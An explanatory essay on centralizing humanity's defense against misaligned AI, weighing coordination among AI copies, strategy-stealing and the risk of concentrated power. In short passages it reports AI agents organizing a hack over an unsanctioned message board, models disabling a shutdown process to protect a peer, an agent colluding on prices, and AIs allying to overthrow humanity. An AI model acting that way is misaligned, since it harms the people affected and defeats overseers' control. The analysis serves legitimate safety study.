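# Centralizing humanity's defense against misaligned AI and the risk of concentrated power

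## What would it mean to centralize the defense against misaligned AI?

Misaligned AI is an AI system that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend and would reject. If such a system became capable enough, people might be unable to correct it or switch it off. Some AI safety researchers study how to prevent that, or how people could defend themselves if prevention failed. The defense would involve many countries and companies, because a model can run anywhere that has enough computers. Centralizing the defense means giving some or all of this work to a central authority, a single body whose decisions on the defense bind all participants. That authority could be a treaty organization, a single government or, in some proposals, another AI system.

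A body strong enough to defend humanity against misaligned AI could also misuse its power. In *Advanced AI as a Global Public Good and a Global Risk*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio (2025) describes three ways very powerful AI could lead to catastrophe. Weak actors could use it to cause chaos, strong actors could use it to concentrate power in their own hands, and people could lose control of the AI itself, which Bengio then calls rogue. Power is concentrated when one person, group, state or AI system can act without effective checks by others. Bengio is right to list this risk separately from rogue AI, since the world could avoid either one and still suffer the other, and a defense against rogue AI could even cause power to become concentrated.

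Bengio recalled in *AI and Catastrophic Risk* that he and Geoffrey Hinton signed a statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with them, publicly disagreed. If LeCun is right, a central authority would bring its own dangers and have little benefit.

### Why copies of one model might act together

In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (2026), Bengio offers several hypotheses about how ordinary training can give AI systems unintended goals. Developers first train a model to imitate a vast amount of human writing, and the patterns it learns reflect the goals of the people who wrote it. They then use reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model through trial and error to make high-scoring behavior more likely. The score depends partly on the approval of human raters, who often prefer a flattering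 answer to a true one. Bengio also expects something like self-preservation to appear without any developer asking for it, because staying in operation helps with almost any other goal. He cautions that when he writes that a system "seeks" something, he is describing its behavior and making no claim about consciousness.

By the same logic, agents (AI systems that act through software tools) have reason to collaborate whenever their goals overlap. The overlap is greatest among copies of one model. A developer can run thousands of copies at once, and they all have the same weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and therefore whatever goals training produced.

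A unified adversary is a group of many AI systems or copies that pursue one plan without bargaining among themselves. People with different goals have to bargain, and they can fail to agree even when a deal would benefit everyone. For example, two firms could save $10 million by sharing a warehouse, but the deal fails if each insists on $7 million of the saving. Two copies of a model that aim at the same final result don't have this problem, because neither loses anything when the other gets more of the credit.

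Copies of an AI with identical weights may still be rivals. If training gave them the goal "get a high score on my own task", the word "my" refers to a different task for each copy. Participants in *Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, disagreed about this. One asked what would happen if billions of uploaded copies of the mathematician John von Neumann decided that they should be in charge. The skeptic who had started the discussion replied that cooperating even with a near-copy of oneself is not trivial, and that most of the copies would end up working for whichever human group they were closest to. He also doubted that AI systems could build trust by reading one another's code, which he compared to people trying to coordinate by looking at each other's MRI scans. Others thought that AI systems could negotiate and jointly build a successor whose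 values were a compromise between their own, which people can hardly do at all.

Experiments give some support to the view that AIs could coordinate with each other. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) tested more than 20 models on games in which players must make matching choices without communicating, like two people who get separated in an unfamiliar city and both head for the main station. The models often did as well as humans or better, but they consistently failed when the obvious choice depended on numerical common sense or cultural nuance. De Marzo and colleagues tested whether groups of agents could reach a consensus. According to ScienceAlert's *1000 AI agents started agreeing without anyone telling them to*, more capable models could generally do so in larger groups, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, did so even with 1,000 agents, the largest group tested.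 Reaching agreement in a laboratory is very different from planning together against human overseers, but agents have also coordinated outside such games. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how OpenAI agents used an unsanctioned message board to organize a multi-day hack of the company Hugging Face.

An AI takeover may not require perfect unity among the AIs. Another contributor to the LessWrong discussion pointed out that the conquistadors conquered large parts of the Americas while fighting each other.

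### Why states and companies do not

States and companies each want to survive a misaligned AI, but they also want to get ahead of one another. In *How to stop the AI apocalypse* (2026), the economist Kaushik Basu treats the race between them as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which, whatever the other player does, each does better by defecting, but both end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

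In a made-up example, two developers can each hold back or race. If both hold back, each gets a payoff of 3. If only one races, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. If both race, each gets 1. Each developer gets more by racing, whether its rival holds back (5 instead of 3) or races (1 instead of 0), so both race and get 1 each.

If an outside body imposes a fine of 3 on every developer that races, racing brings 2 against a cautious rival and −2 against a reckless one, so holding back is the better choice in both cases. The two companies remain separate and continue to compete, giving up only the power to ignore the rule. The fine works only if the body can detect racing and collect the money, which is hard to do between states. Basu doubts that coordination among companies would be enough, because China could surge ahead if the United States held back.

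Bengio rejects the idea that anyone is trapped. In *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*, given in September 2026, he said that the race is "not a law of nature" and that the companies could slow down if they chose. His claim has some support, since OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models that same month and accepted a competitive disadvantage, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*. OpenAI still wants common standards so that developers who put safety first do not lose ground for it, which is roughly what the fine does in the example.

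How much these divisions would handicap people against a unified adversary depends partly on whether the strategy-stealing assumption is true. Under this assumption, for any strategy an unaligned AI uses to gain influence, a human group of similar size can use an equivalent one.

### Five tasks that need not go together

The defense consists of five tasks: detecting a threat, deciding on a response, carrying it out, building defensive AI, and enforcing rules on AI development. A central authority could take over any one of these tasks without taking over the others.

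If a misaligned model copied itself onto rented computers in four countries, a cloud company in each country might notice some odd traffic and think little of it. A shared center that received all four reports might recognize the pattern, and it wouldn't need power over anyone to do so. Bengio asked the Security Council for a similar arrangement, with a common definition of AI incidents and a shared reporting mechanism.

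Someone must then decide whether to cut off the four data centers, which may also serve hospitals and banks. A central body could make that decision even if others controlled the switches. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Hélène Landemore, 2026) proposes centralizing a different decision, how fast AI should develop, in a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of both AI companies and national governments. The assembly would have no inspectors or soldiers, so others would have to carry out its decisions.

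Carrying out the response means cutting the power, by force if an owner refuses. The four governments could each do this at home, or they could put their cyber units under one commander for the operation. Building defensive AI might mean building a system that searches for remaining copies of the misaligned AI and repairs the flaws they used to get in. One laboratory could build it for everyone and let each country run its own copy.

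The last task, enforcement, begins long before any emergency, with rules on who may train powerful models and how developers must guard the weights. Bengio wants states to license frontier AI (the most capable current models) as they license medicines, aviation and nuclear energy. This work is currently scattered across institutions. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* (2026) describes a layered arrangement still taking shape: the UN offers a place to coordinate, standards bodies write technical requirements, national governments make and enforce the law, and independent evaluators check compliance. It is still unsettled who has the power to enforce which rules.

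One government can sometimes restrict access to AI worldwide without any global body. Biometric Update reports that in June 2026 a US directive required Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models after concern about a reported way around their safeguards. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone for 18 days. A single authority was able to act quickly, but the shutdown went far beyond what the directive required, and it remained unclear how anyone could review the evidence behind the order.

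The tasks are harder to separate in practice than on paper. If only one center sees the raw reports, the governments with formal authority to decide will have to rely on what the center chooses to show them. A laboratory with far better defensive AI than anyone else may be able to carry out most responses alone, regardless of who is in command under its charter.

### Four forms of central control, and the federated alternative

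Proposals for a central authority combine the tasks in different ways. In a joint command, states assign forces to one commander for a stated purpose, and the command takes over the decision and the response during a crisis. A regulator with binding powers works mostly before the crisis. It grants licenses, inspects developers and can forbid a training run, and it doesn't need an army or an AI laboratory.

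A monopoly on frontier AI development goes further by allowing only one project to build the most capable systems. *AGI and World Government* (2026), a work-in-progress note from the research organization Forethought, explains how such a project could turn into a government without anyone planning it. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that matches people across most mental work. If developers can align it, somebody must decide which instructions it follows, and by default that will be the project's board. If AGI then rapidly improves itself into superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, the board controls a system no other actor can match and can disarm rivals or stop them from building their own. Much depends on how fast and how large that leap is, which Forethought admits nobody knows. The note therefore suggests that the first AGI project be multilateral and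 run under an explicitly interim arrangement, to be renegotiated after a set number of years.

In the last form, one AI system acts for everyone. It watches for threats, chooses the response and carries it out, perhaps faster than any committee could meet. The system may itself be misaligned, which would make it a threat. Even if it obeys perfectly, the outcome depends on who gives the orders. Bengio (2024) notes in *National and International Security in an AGI Context* that whoever dictates a superintelligence's questions and goals could exploit its intellectual power.

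In a federated design, members keep their own powers and assets but share some functions under agreed rules. The table compares it with the four central forms, each in its pure version, though real proposals mix them.

| Design | Detect | Decide | Carry out | Build defensive AI | Enforce rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint command | Members pool reports | Center | Center, with members' forces | Members | Members |
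| Regulator with binding powers | Center inspects developers | Center, on rules only | Members | Members and companies | Center |
| Monopoly on frontier AI | Members | Members | Members | Center | Center keeps rivals out |
| One AI system for everyone | Center | Center | Center | Center | Center |
| Federated design | Members pool reports | Each member | Each member, with help | Several developers | Each member, to a common standard |

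OpenAI's proposal of November 2026 sits near the bottom row. According to People Matters, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead the company, want shared limits on how far AI may surpass human ability, and they want developers to prove their safeguards before passing each new threshold. Developers would continue to compete, which Altman and Brockman defend partly by arguing that competition keeps power from collecting in one organization. They have an obvious interest in an arrangement that leaves OpenAI intact, though that does not make the argument wrong. But a shared limit binds developers only if somebody can punish those who break it, and giving somebody that power would move the design some way up the table toward the regulator.

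### The dilemma

Humanity may lose the world to a misaligned AI if it is too divided, but unifying too much may give a few people the same power the AI would have had. To illustrate, if strength were a single number, a divided humanity might bring only 40 to a fight because its members hesitate, quarrel and leave the work to others, while a unified AI brings 60. If the AI brought less than 40, nobody would need a central authority. To defeat an AI with 60, a central authority must command more than 60, which is also enough to defeat and rule a divided humanity. The authority would still have that strength after the AI was gone.

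Some writers worry more about people using AI to seize power than about AI itself turning on humanity. Basu thinks a handful of very rich people using AI to set up a global police state is a more realistic prospect than AI swarms turning on their creators. He also says that atomic bombs were used in war only while one country had a monopoly on them, and that restraint took hold after others acquired the bomb. However, the American monopoly lasted until 1949, and the United States dropped no atomic bombs on anyone in the monopoly's last four years, which weakens the example.

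*Paths to extreme power concentration* (2026), by a LessWrong writer who posts as nonplus, estimates a probability of roughly 23% that control of the future will fall to a group of under 25 people. The estimate takes for granted that developers build superintelligence this century and solve alignment, so it excludes the risk from misaligned AI. The figure is rough, because both the direct guesses and the inputs to a simple model are gut estimates. Most of the risk involves a head of government. Routes that involve only the leader of an AI company add up to about 8%, which is low mainly because a company has to get past its own state. These estimates are not specific to a defense authority, but heads of government are the people most likely to direct one, and such an authority could remove the obstacle that the state poses to companies.

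The fewer people are in control, the worse the outcome would be. Forethought measures this in powers of ten. Going from one ruler to a coalition of democracies with a hundred million citizens adds eight powers of ten, and going from there to all of humanity adds only one or two more. On that view, a coalition that leaves out most of the world is still far better than an autocrat. But this assumes that every citizen of a member state has a real say. If a central authority escaped its checks, those citizens would have as little say as anyone else.

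The dilemma's weak point is that it treats defensive strength as a single number. The power to shut down a data center is useful against an AI that runs there but much less useful against a crowd or a parliament, so some kinds of defensive strength may do little to help a would-be ruler. The risk also depends on whether the authority has its own forces or borrows them from states. If a commander turned borrowed troops against the states that lent them, those states would probably call them home. They couldn't do that if the force consisted of AI systems that only headquarters controls.

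## Must humans act as one to match a unified AI?

Some divisions among people don't weaken their defense against an AI, although the dilemma assumes they do. In *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano imagines that people control 99% of the world's resources and an unaligned AI controls 1%. If people form 99 groups, each as good at gaining influence as the AI, the AI is one of 100 equal competitors and should end up with about a hundredth of the influence, even if the groups have no common plan.

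The argument depends on the strategy-stealing assumption. The influence people gain by matching the AI must also be flexible, so that they can decide how to use it later, once they know what they want in the long run. Christiano thinks the assumption is most plausible for gathering resources. An aligned AI can run the same business as an unaligned one and pay the profits into a different bank account.

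He lists eleven ways the assumption could fail and concludes that it isn't really true but is a good enough approximation to act on. In a poll attached to the post, 23 readers estimated the probability that he was right about this. The median was 28%, and only four gave more than 50%. Anyone could answer, so the poll mostly shows that people who knew the argument well disagreed about it.

### Taylor's theorem

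Christiano took the argument about 99 groups from Jessica Taylor, who had proved a version of it for what she calls symmetric unit-sum games. In these games, every player picks an action from the same list, and the rules then divide a fixed prize into shares that are never negative and always add up to 1. The division may depend on a fact that nobody knows in advance. A game is symmetric if two players who swap actions also swap shares.

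Let k be a whole number greater than 1. Taylor proved that a coalition with at least (k − 1)/k of the players can secure at least (k − 1)/k of the prize on average, whatever the unknown fact turns out to be, if it knows the policy of the other players. A policy is a plan for what each player in a group does, and it may include coin tosses.

To prove this, we can treat everyone outside the majority coalition as one adversary. The adversary has at most 1/k of the players, so the coalition can form k − 1 blocs of the adversary's size, perhaps with a few players left over. Each bloc adopts the adversary's policy but makes its random choices independently. By symmetry, the k groups all have the same expected share. These shares cannot add up to more than 1, so the adversary's expected share is at most 1/k, and the rest goes to the coalition.

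For k = 4, suppose an AI controls two of eight players and people control the other six. Each player goes to one of two mines, only one of which holds ore. The players who went to that mine split the ore equally, or all eight split it if nobody went there. The AI sends one player to each mine. People form three pairs, and each pair also sends one player to each mine. Whichever mine holds the ore, four players share it and one of them belongs to the AI, so people get 75% of the ore.

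They could easily do worse. If each of the six picks a mine by coin toss, without consulting anyone, people get about 72% of the ore on average, because sometimes too many of them go to the wrong mine. If a commander sends all six to the north mine, and the ore is equally likely to be in either, they average only 43%, because they get six sevenths of the ore half the time and nothing the other half. A commander who sent three to each mine would get them 75%, but the three pairs got the same share without a commander.

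Taylor says the majority's policy requires no more coordination than the adversary already has. Members of a bloc may need a shared plan or secret, but the blocs need nothing from one another. This matters because a small group can probably spy on a large one more easily than the reverse, and a secret that all of humanity had to keep would soon leak.

So how much people need to unite depends on how many resources the adversary has. The Netherlands produces roughly one percent of world output, and a state of that size can already act as one for many purposes. Against an AI with a quarter of the world's resources, each bloc would need a quarter of them too.

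Unity across the blocs can still help, because a majority may be able to get more than its proportional share, as Taylor also proved. Suppose 100 players each pick a number from 1 to 100, and those who picked the most popular number split the prize. An AI controls 25 players and makes them all pick the same random number. If the other 75 secretly agree on a random number, they take everything 99 times in 100 and three quarters the other time, which averages 99.75%. If they split into three separate blocs that each picked at random, they would average 75%. They would also fall back to 75% if a single spy told the AI their number. Christiano notes that a large human coalition can do more than copy, since a majority can stop a minority from doing something bad. But an AI that held the majority could use the same strategy against people, and the theorem gives no guarantee for people once they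 have less than half.

### The player left over

The guarantee is weaker when the majority does not divide evenly into blocs. In a game raised in discussion of the theorem, five players each pick red or blue. Each member of the smaller group gets a dollar from each member of the larger group, and nobody pays if all five pick the same color.

A team of two can always beat the other three by picking different colors. If the three all pick blue, the team's red player collects $4 and its blue player pays $1, so the team gains $3. The three do best to split, say two blue and one red. The two red players then collect $3 each and the three blue players pay $2 each, so the team still gains $1 and the other three together lose $1.

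We can turn dollars into shares by adding 2 to each player's result, so that nobody is below zero, and dividing by the new total of 10. The three players are 60% of the group but get at most (6 − 1)/10, or 50%. The theorem guarantees exactly this share, because three fifths lies between one half and two thirds, so the largest k that fits is 2.

A central authority would not help the three. They lose even if they act as one and see the other team's colors before they choose, because the rules penalize the larger group and three players can't be divided into pairs. Two of them can avoid the loss by pairing off and copying the team of two. Each pair then gains $1, and the fifth player loses $2 whichever color he picks. In shares, the human pair gets 50% and the fifth player gets nothing. The theorem protects humanity's total, but not the people left out of the blocs.

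The rounding hardly matters when the adversary is small. If an AI has 1.5% of the players, the theorem guarantees people 98.48% instead of 98.5%. The rounding lowers the guarantee by ten percentage points in the color game only because the adversary there has 40% of the players.

### What the real contest adds

Taylor's players are interchangeable, but people and AI systems are not. An AI needs no food or clean air, so it could threaten people with an engineered plague, and they could not make the same threat in return. Christiano points out that people may also have an advantage, because AI depends on complicated infrastructure that they could attack.

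Lukas Finnveden pointed out in a comment on Christiano's post that Taylor's argument also depends on one side's gain being the other's loss, whereas in reality a group can threaten to destroy what everyone is competing for. A 1% minority could threaten to destroy the world unless it got half. The other 99% couldn't copy this strategy, because they want the world to survive.

People also want things other than long-run influence. If the AI puts all of its 1% into gaining influence and people put in only a tenth of their 99%, the AI has 1 unit to their 9.9 and gets about 9% of the influence instead of 1%. Joe Carlsmith, who has given a talk on failures of strategy-stealing, worries that this could happen even after developers have solved alignment. Those who value things like beauty or the prevention of suffering might lose to those with "locust-like" values, who seek growth and power for their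 own sake. Uniting would not solve this problem unless people also agreed to restrain whoever held such values.

The proof also assumes that the adversary's policy is known. In the comments on Christiano's post, Wei Dai, who has written a good deal about AI risk, objected that a misaligned AI might follow a strategy that people and their AI can't observe or understand. Christiano replied that nobody has to observe it. In game theory, strategy-stealing means using a strategy the opponent could have used, and people's own AI could run the same kind of search that led the misaligned AI to its plan.

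Wei Dai answered with an example from chess. A person playing a superhuman AI may see that the AI keeps getting better positions, but can do nothing about it except let another AI choose every move. An AI that did only what its user understood and wanted would lose. Christiano thought that a user who knows others are gathering more useful resources can want those resources too, and the AI would then go after them, though he said he might be missing something.

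His answer works for money and computers, whose value everyone can see. It is less convincing for a move that makes sense only twenty moves later, because the user would have to approve it on trust. If Wei Dai is right, people can keep up only by handing control to their own AI, and a world government would face the same choice as a small state.

Copying also takes time, and strategy-stealing doesn't help if the AI's first move decides the contest before people can copy it. Suppose the AI starts with 1 unit of resources against humanity's 99 and finds a way to double its holdings every month, while people's holdings stay the same until they learn the method. If they learn it after three months, the AI has 8 units, about 7% of the total, and its share stops growing. If they take seven months, it has 128 units, which is a majority. A draft of *The Polarity Problem* argues more generally that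 one system will probably dominate if the first power-seeking AI gains power quickly compared with the time until a second one appears.

The starting assumptions may also be too optimistic. Rohin Shah, who summarized Christiano's post for a newsletter, agreed that people with 99% of resources and a solution to alignment would probably keep their 99%. But he usually worries about scenarios where people fail to solve alignment and deploy the systems anyway, and he expects unaligned AIs to get most of the resources in those scenarios.

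### Unity inside a bloc

Even a human bloc of the right size must coordinate as well as the AI, and copies of one model may coordinate far better than the citizens of any country. One of Christiano's eleven failures is that unaligned AIs with 1% of resources might form a very efficient coalition, while people could not form 99 others to compete with it.

He thinks people have tolerable remedies. They can divide what they produce together, delegate decisions to parties they trust, or hold a lottery. For example, ten groups that each own a tenth of a stock of resources, and cannot agree on how to use it, could each accept a one-in-ten chance of controlling all of it. The lottery ends the bargaining and is fair in advance, but it leaves one group in control of everything, which is the concentration of power that a federated design is supposed to avoid.

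Wei Dai doubts that coordination would be so easy. In *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*, he considers what happens if AI systems can merge into a single agent. A human bloc might want its own AI systems to do the same. But an AI that lets people shut it down or change it probably can't merge with one that doesn't, or with one that answers to different people. Keeping its AI systems under human control would then leave the bloc less united than its adversary.

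The theorem also assumes that every bloc follows the recipe. Real blocs would choose their own strategies. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) warns that such interactions often have several stable outcomes, with no guarantee that separate choices lead to a good one for the group. In the color game, one person ended up with nothing because two others chose sensibly for themselves. Blocs might also leave shared work to one another, especially weakest-link tasks, where the worst performer determines the result for everyone.

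### Would misaligned AIs act as one?

People would need less unity if the misaligned AIs were divided too. Suppose AI systems hold 20% of the world's resources but are split into four rival groups that hold 5% each and don't coordinate. A human bloc would then need only 5% to match any one of them. Some people therefore hope to turn misaligned AIs against each other, for instance by having one supervise another and rewarding the supervisor for reporting a plot.

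*A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans*, a forum post, argues that this would fail, partly because good reasoners can predict each other. Two criminals who know each other well may give matching alibis without having agreed on the details, but their alibis will contradict that of a third criminal they barely know, even if neither meant to betray him.

The post puts more weight on how often the parties talk. In its example, a tribal leader offers to help one colonial power trap another. The two powers hate each other more than they dislike him, but they meet with each other far more often than with him. Both see through the scheme, and the power he approached uses his offer as leverage in its other negotiations. Eventually its rival makes a better offer, and the two powers make a deal without him. Humans would be in his position if AI systems could agree on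 a treaty in the time a human committee needs to draft a letter.

Rivalry may not stop two AIs from cooperating against humanity. Suppose they have incompatible plans for the world, and each values full control at 1 and anything else at 0. If they overthrow humanity together and let a coin toss decide which of them takes control, each has an expected value of 0.5, compared with 0 if it is shut down. The deal would be worthless to them only in special cases, such as when their goals are exact opposites and each values the other's victory at −1.

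But a revolt may fail. If it has a 40% chance of success and failure means shutdown, it is worth 0.2 to each AI, where 1 is everything that AI wants. People could break the alliance by promising one of them something it values at 0.25 in return for exposing the plot. If the revolt has a 90% chance, it is worth 0.45, and people would have to offer almost half of everything the AI wants. People must therefore offer more to divide the AIs as they grow stronger. The AI must also believe the promise, and it has less reason to believe one state among nearly two hundred than a body that can bind them all. This is a better argument for unity than the fear of being outnumbered, though it only justifies having a common negotiator.

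Critics of *A Common-Sense Case* answered that colonial powers mostly fought one another. One commenter argued that the Cherokee fared much better than the Pequot, and that each people's choice of colonial allies probably mattered. The post's author asked how often such maneuvering had left the colonized better off. The same commenter expected partly aligned AIs to unite around their shared concern for people, much as the Allies in the Second World War united around democracy. The misaligned AIs would respond by forming a coalition of convenience. If so, humans would have AI allies against the misaligned AIs.

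Another commenter thought AIs would have little opportunity to conspire. An AI service might assess a hospital patient, discard the case within milliseconds and then assess the stability of a building, with no information about who had sent either request or whether anyone was watching. Much software works this way, but some AI agents now run for days and leave messages for one another, as OpenAI's did in the Hugging Face hack.

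Eric Drexler rejects the idea that advanced AIs will inevitably collude. In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, he argues that collusion tends to get harder as more participants are involved and as their knowledge and roles diverge. Developers can create these conditions by having some systems audit others or attack the plans they propose. Critics usually reply that very capable systems would see that they all gain by cooperating, and would not betray each other just because their designers hoped they would. Drexler's conditions seem most useful for large groups of systems that answer limited questions, and much less useful for two superintelligences that can negotiate freely.

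Evidence from current models on his view is mixed. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* found that every model tested sometimes violated its instructions in order to protect another model, in some cases by disabling a shutdown process. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) describes an Andon Labs test in which Claude Opus 4.6 competed with other agents in a simulated market. Claude proposed common prices to its rivals and later noted that "my pricing coordination worked." Competition did not prevent collusion here, but sellers can all profit from a higher price at their customers' expense. An auditor rewarded only for exposing another system's plot has less to gain from joining it, unless the plotters can offer more than the reward.

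## Why might defense need a central authority?

People may be able to match an AI without uniting, but some parts of the defense could fail if a single country does its share badly. In *From weakest-link to best-shot* (1983), the economist Jack Hirshleifer described three ways separate efforts combine into a shared result. The result equals the smallest effort in a weakest-link task, the largest in a best-shot task, and the total in a summed task. If three countries make efforts of 2, 5 and 9, the result is 2 in a weakest-link task, 9 in a best-shot task and 16 in a summed task.

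Jonathan Anomaly's 2009 review of economist Scott Barrett's book *Why Cooperate?* gives an example of each. Eradicating polio is a weakest-link task, because the disease must disappear from every country. Diverting an asteroid is a best-shot task, because one country's missile system could protect everyone. Slowing climate change is a summed task, and it can succeed without Monaco and Montenegro, which emit too little to matter.

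Enforcing rules on AI development is mostly a weakest-link task, because a reckless developer can move to the country with the laxest rules. Shutting down an AI is similar, because it can start again later if one copy of its weights survives. Building defensive AI is a best-shot task if the best laboratory shares its work. Detection is closer to a summed task, because each report of unusual traffic makes the pattern easier to see.

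Which type of task deciding on a response is depends on the voting rule. If every member must agree, the most reluctant member determines the outcome, as in a weakest-link task. If any one member can order a shutdown, the decision works like a best-shot task, and under majority voting it works like a summed one.

A shutdown may also tolerate more failure than polio eradication. An AI that survives only in one small country with 1% of the world's computers has escaped, but it has little computing power. If it could still do great harm, every country would have to shut it down. Otherwise, the countries with most of the computers could contain it by themselves.

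### Twenty jurisdictions

If 20 jurisdictions must each deny a rogue AI computing power, and each independently succeeds 98% of the time, the chance that all 20 succeed is 0.98^20, or about 67%. The AI would find at least one refuge about a third of the time. With 190 jurisdictions, the chance that all succeed would be about 2%. For a 95% chance that all 20 succeed, each would have to succeed 99.74% of the time, failing about once in 390 attempts instead of once in 50.

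A central authority could improve these odds by spending money where it does the most good. If 19 jurisdictions succeed 99% of the time and one succeeds only 70% of the time, all 20 succeed about 58% of the time. Making the 19 perfect would raise that to 70%, but bringing the weak one up to 99% would raise it to 82%. But governments tend to spend at home, where their voters live. A central authority could send engineers and inspectors to the weak jurisdiction and penalize it if it turned them away.

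A central authority would still need local agencies to cut the power, though. If it sends its order to the same 20 agencies and each carries it out 98% of the time, all 20 succeed 67% of the time, as before. If the agencies must also wait for an order that arrives in time only 98% of the time, the figure falls to about 65%. A central authority therefore helps only if it makes the local agencies more reliable or replaces them with better ones of its own.

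It could also make them fail together. If all 20 jurisdictions used the same software, and that software caused all their failures, they would all succeed 98% of the time. The other 2% of the time, the AI would have access to computers in all 20 at once.

### Would countries do their share anyway?

Hirshleifer showed that the shortfall in voluntary effort is smallest in weakest-link tasks, larger in summed ones, and largest in best-shot ones, which suggests that best-shot tasks need a center more than weakest-link tasks do. For example, if ten towns share one sea wall, a single low section floods them all, so each town has a reason to keep its own section high. If the towns instead need one flood barrier at the river mouth, each may wait for another to build it. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) tested this pattern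 and found strong support for it.

On this reasoning, defensive AI may need central funding more than a shutdown needs central command. For example, if a defensive system costs 30 and is worth 10 to each of 20 countries, it is worth 200 in total, but no country would build it alone. The countries could build it together by paying 1.5 each. They would need a common budget, but not a central command over their police or armed forces.

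Unlike the towns, which all want to stay dry, governments may not care equally about misaligned AI. A government that thinks the danger is exaggerated, or that earns tax revenue from hosting unregulated developers, may be content to be the weakest link. Low effort can also persist among those who do care, because a town gains nothing by building a three-meter wall if its neighbor's wall is only one meter high. Barbieri and Malueg, in *Voluntary Provision of Public Goods with Private Information*, studied weakest-link tasks in which participants know only their own costs. They found several stable outcomes, and even the best of these was inefficient.

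That leaves room for coordination, but coordination may not require an authority. *Transnational Public Goods* (2001) considers tasks in which the smallest efforts affect the outcome most but don't fully determine it, and proves that self-enforcing arrangements can leave the participants better off. The Montreal Protocol, a treaty to protect the ozone layer, worked partly in this way. Once enough countries had signed, it imposed trade sanctions on those that refused to comply, so staying out became expensive. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change, by contrast, applied only to the 38 wealthiest countries, and more than 150 others could benefit without paying.

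Anomaly thinks this comparison is incomplete because the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer had cheap substitutes and fossil fuels did not. Frontier AI looks more like fossil fuels, since a country that gave it up would lose money and military power. To work, sanctions would have to hurt a country more than giving up frontier AI would, and countries with large AI industries could retaliate.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

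The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2019) makes a more drastic case for central control in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been gray. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Atomic bombs turned out to be gray because they require several kilograms of hard-to-produce material. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have made one from glass, metal and a battery. Banning the research would probably have failed, because other scientists would have rediscovered the method, and nobody could have removed all the glass and metal from the world.

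Nick Bostrom's hypothesis is that, if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. The semi-anarchic default condition has three features. States can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that almost everyone opposes. States also have no reliable way to solve coordination problems with each other when vital security interests are at stake. Finally, people's motives vary widely. Many pursue their own interests, and a few would destroy civilization even if doing so badly harmed them.

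Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million, or over 8,000 in a world of 8 billion, could not be deterred from causing mass destruction. Halving their number might reduce the risk by only 5 or 10%, because one person with the right technology might be enough. He therefore concludes that general protection would require extremely effective policing within states and strong governance between them. Policing could stop a lone attacker, but governance between states would be needed to stop two governments that each had reason to strike first.

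If a single attacker could start a pandemic that killed billions, just one state that refused to monitor its citizens would endanger everyone, even if it refused because its constitution protected their privacy. Bostrom also doubts that the world could wait for the danger to appear before acting, because treaties can take decades and the warning might come only hours or days ahead. He suggests that states could build surveillance systems in advance and leave them mostly unused, but concedes that this may make oppression more likely.

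The argument depends on whether a black ball exists, which Bostrom regards as an open question. He says the case for these powers is roughly as strong as the hypothesis is probable, and he does not claim that this case outweighs the dangers of a world government. The argument also supports only a narrow authority, one that can prevent devastation but need not have any say over trade or taxes. Bostrom admits, though, that one superpower strong enough to impose its will would equally satisfy the hypothesis by itself.

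The economist Robin Hanson is skeptical, writing in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, that he has yet to see data showing that small groups are becoming able to do more damage. He also worries that "bad cases make bad law", meaning that people reason badly about policy when they focus on extreme and unlikely scenarios. His point about data counts against a steady trend toward easier destruction, but it is a weaker argument against the risk of a sudden discovery, since no one could have predicted the atomic bomb from trends in conventional explosives.

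### Cheap weapons and dispersed AI

AI could make such a discovery more likely by helping its users design weapons. The danger is greatest where offense is dominant, meaning an attack costs much less than defending against it. If an attacker can choose among ten weapons that cost $1 million each, and defending against each costs $50 million, the defender must spend $500 million to be safe from an attacker who spends $1 million.

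Taylor's theorem suggests that people could match a misaligned AI by forming many equal blocs, but each bloc would then have AI capable of designing these weapons. If 99 blocs each had a 0.1% chance per year of using one, the chance that at least one bloc did so would be about 9% per year. A single holder with the same self-restraint would lower the risk to 0.1%. But that holder might show less restraint, because nobody could strike back.

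Advocates of central control add that delay makes control harder. Suppose training an AI that can design such a weapon costs $1 billion today, and better methods halve the cost every year. After ten years it would cost about $1 million. An authority that began by watching a few dozen companies and governments would then have to watch many small firms and private individuals too. It would need more intrusive powers than an authority that had kept the technology from spreading, and it couldn't recall models that people had already copied.

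Others would rather strengthen the targets. Better air filtration could slow any airborne disease, whoever designed it. Bostrom himself suggests that laboratories could order DNA from a few closely monitored providers instead of buying their own synthesis machines, which would block one route to a biological weapon without restricting AI. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, promotes a broader version of this approach that he calls d/acc, where the "d" stands for "defensive" and "decentralized". He wants to speed up technologies that favor defenders and don't require people to trust a central power.

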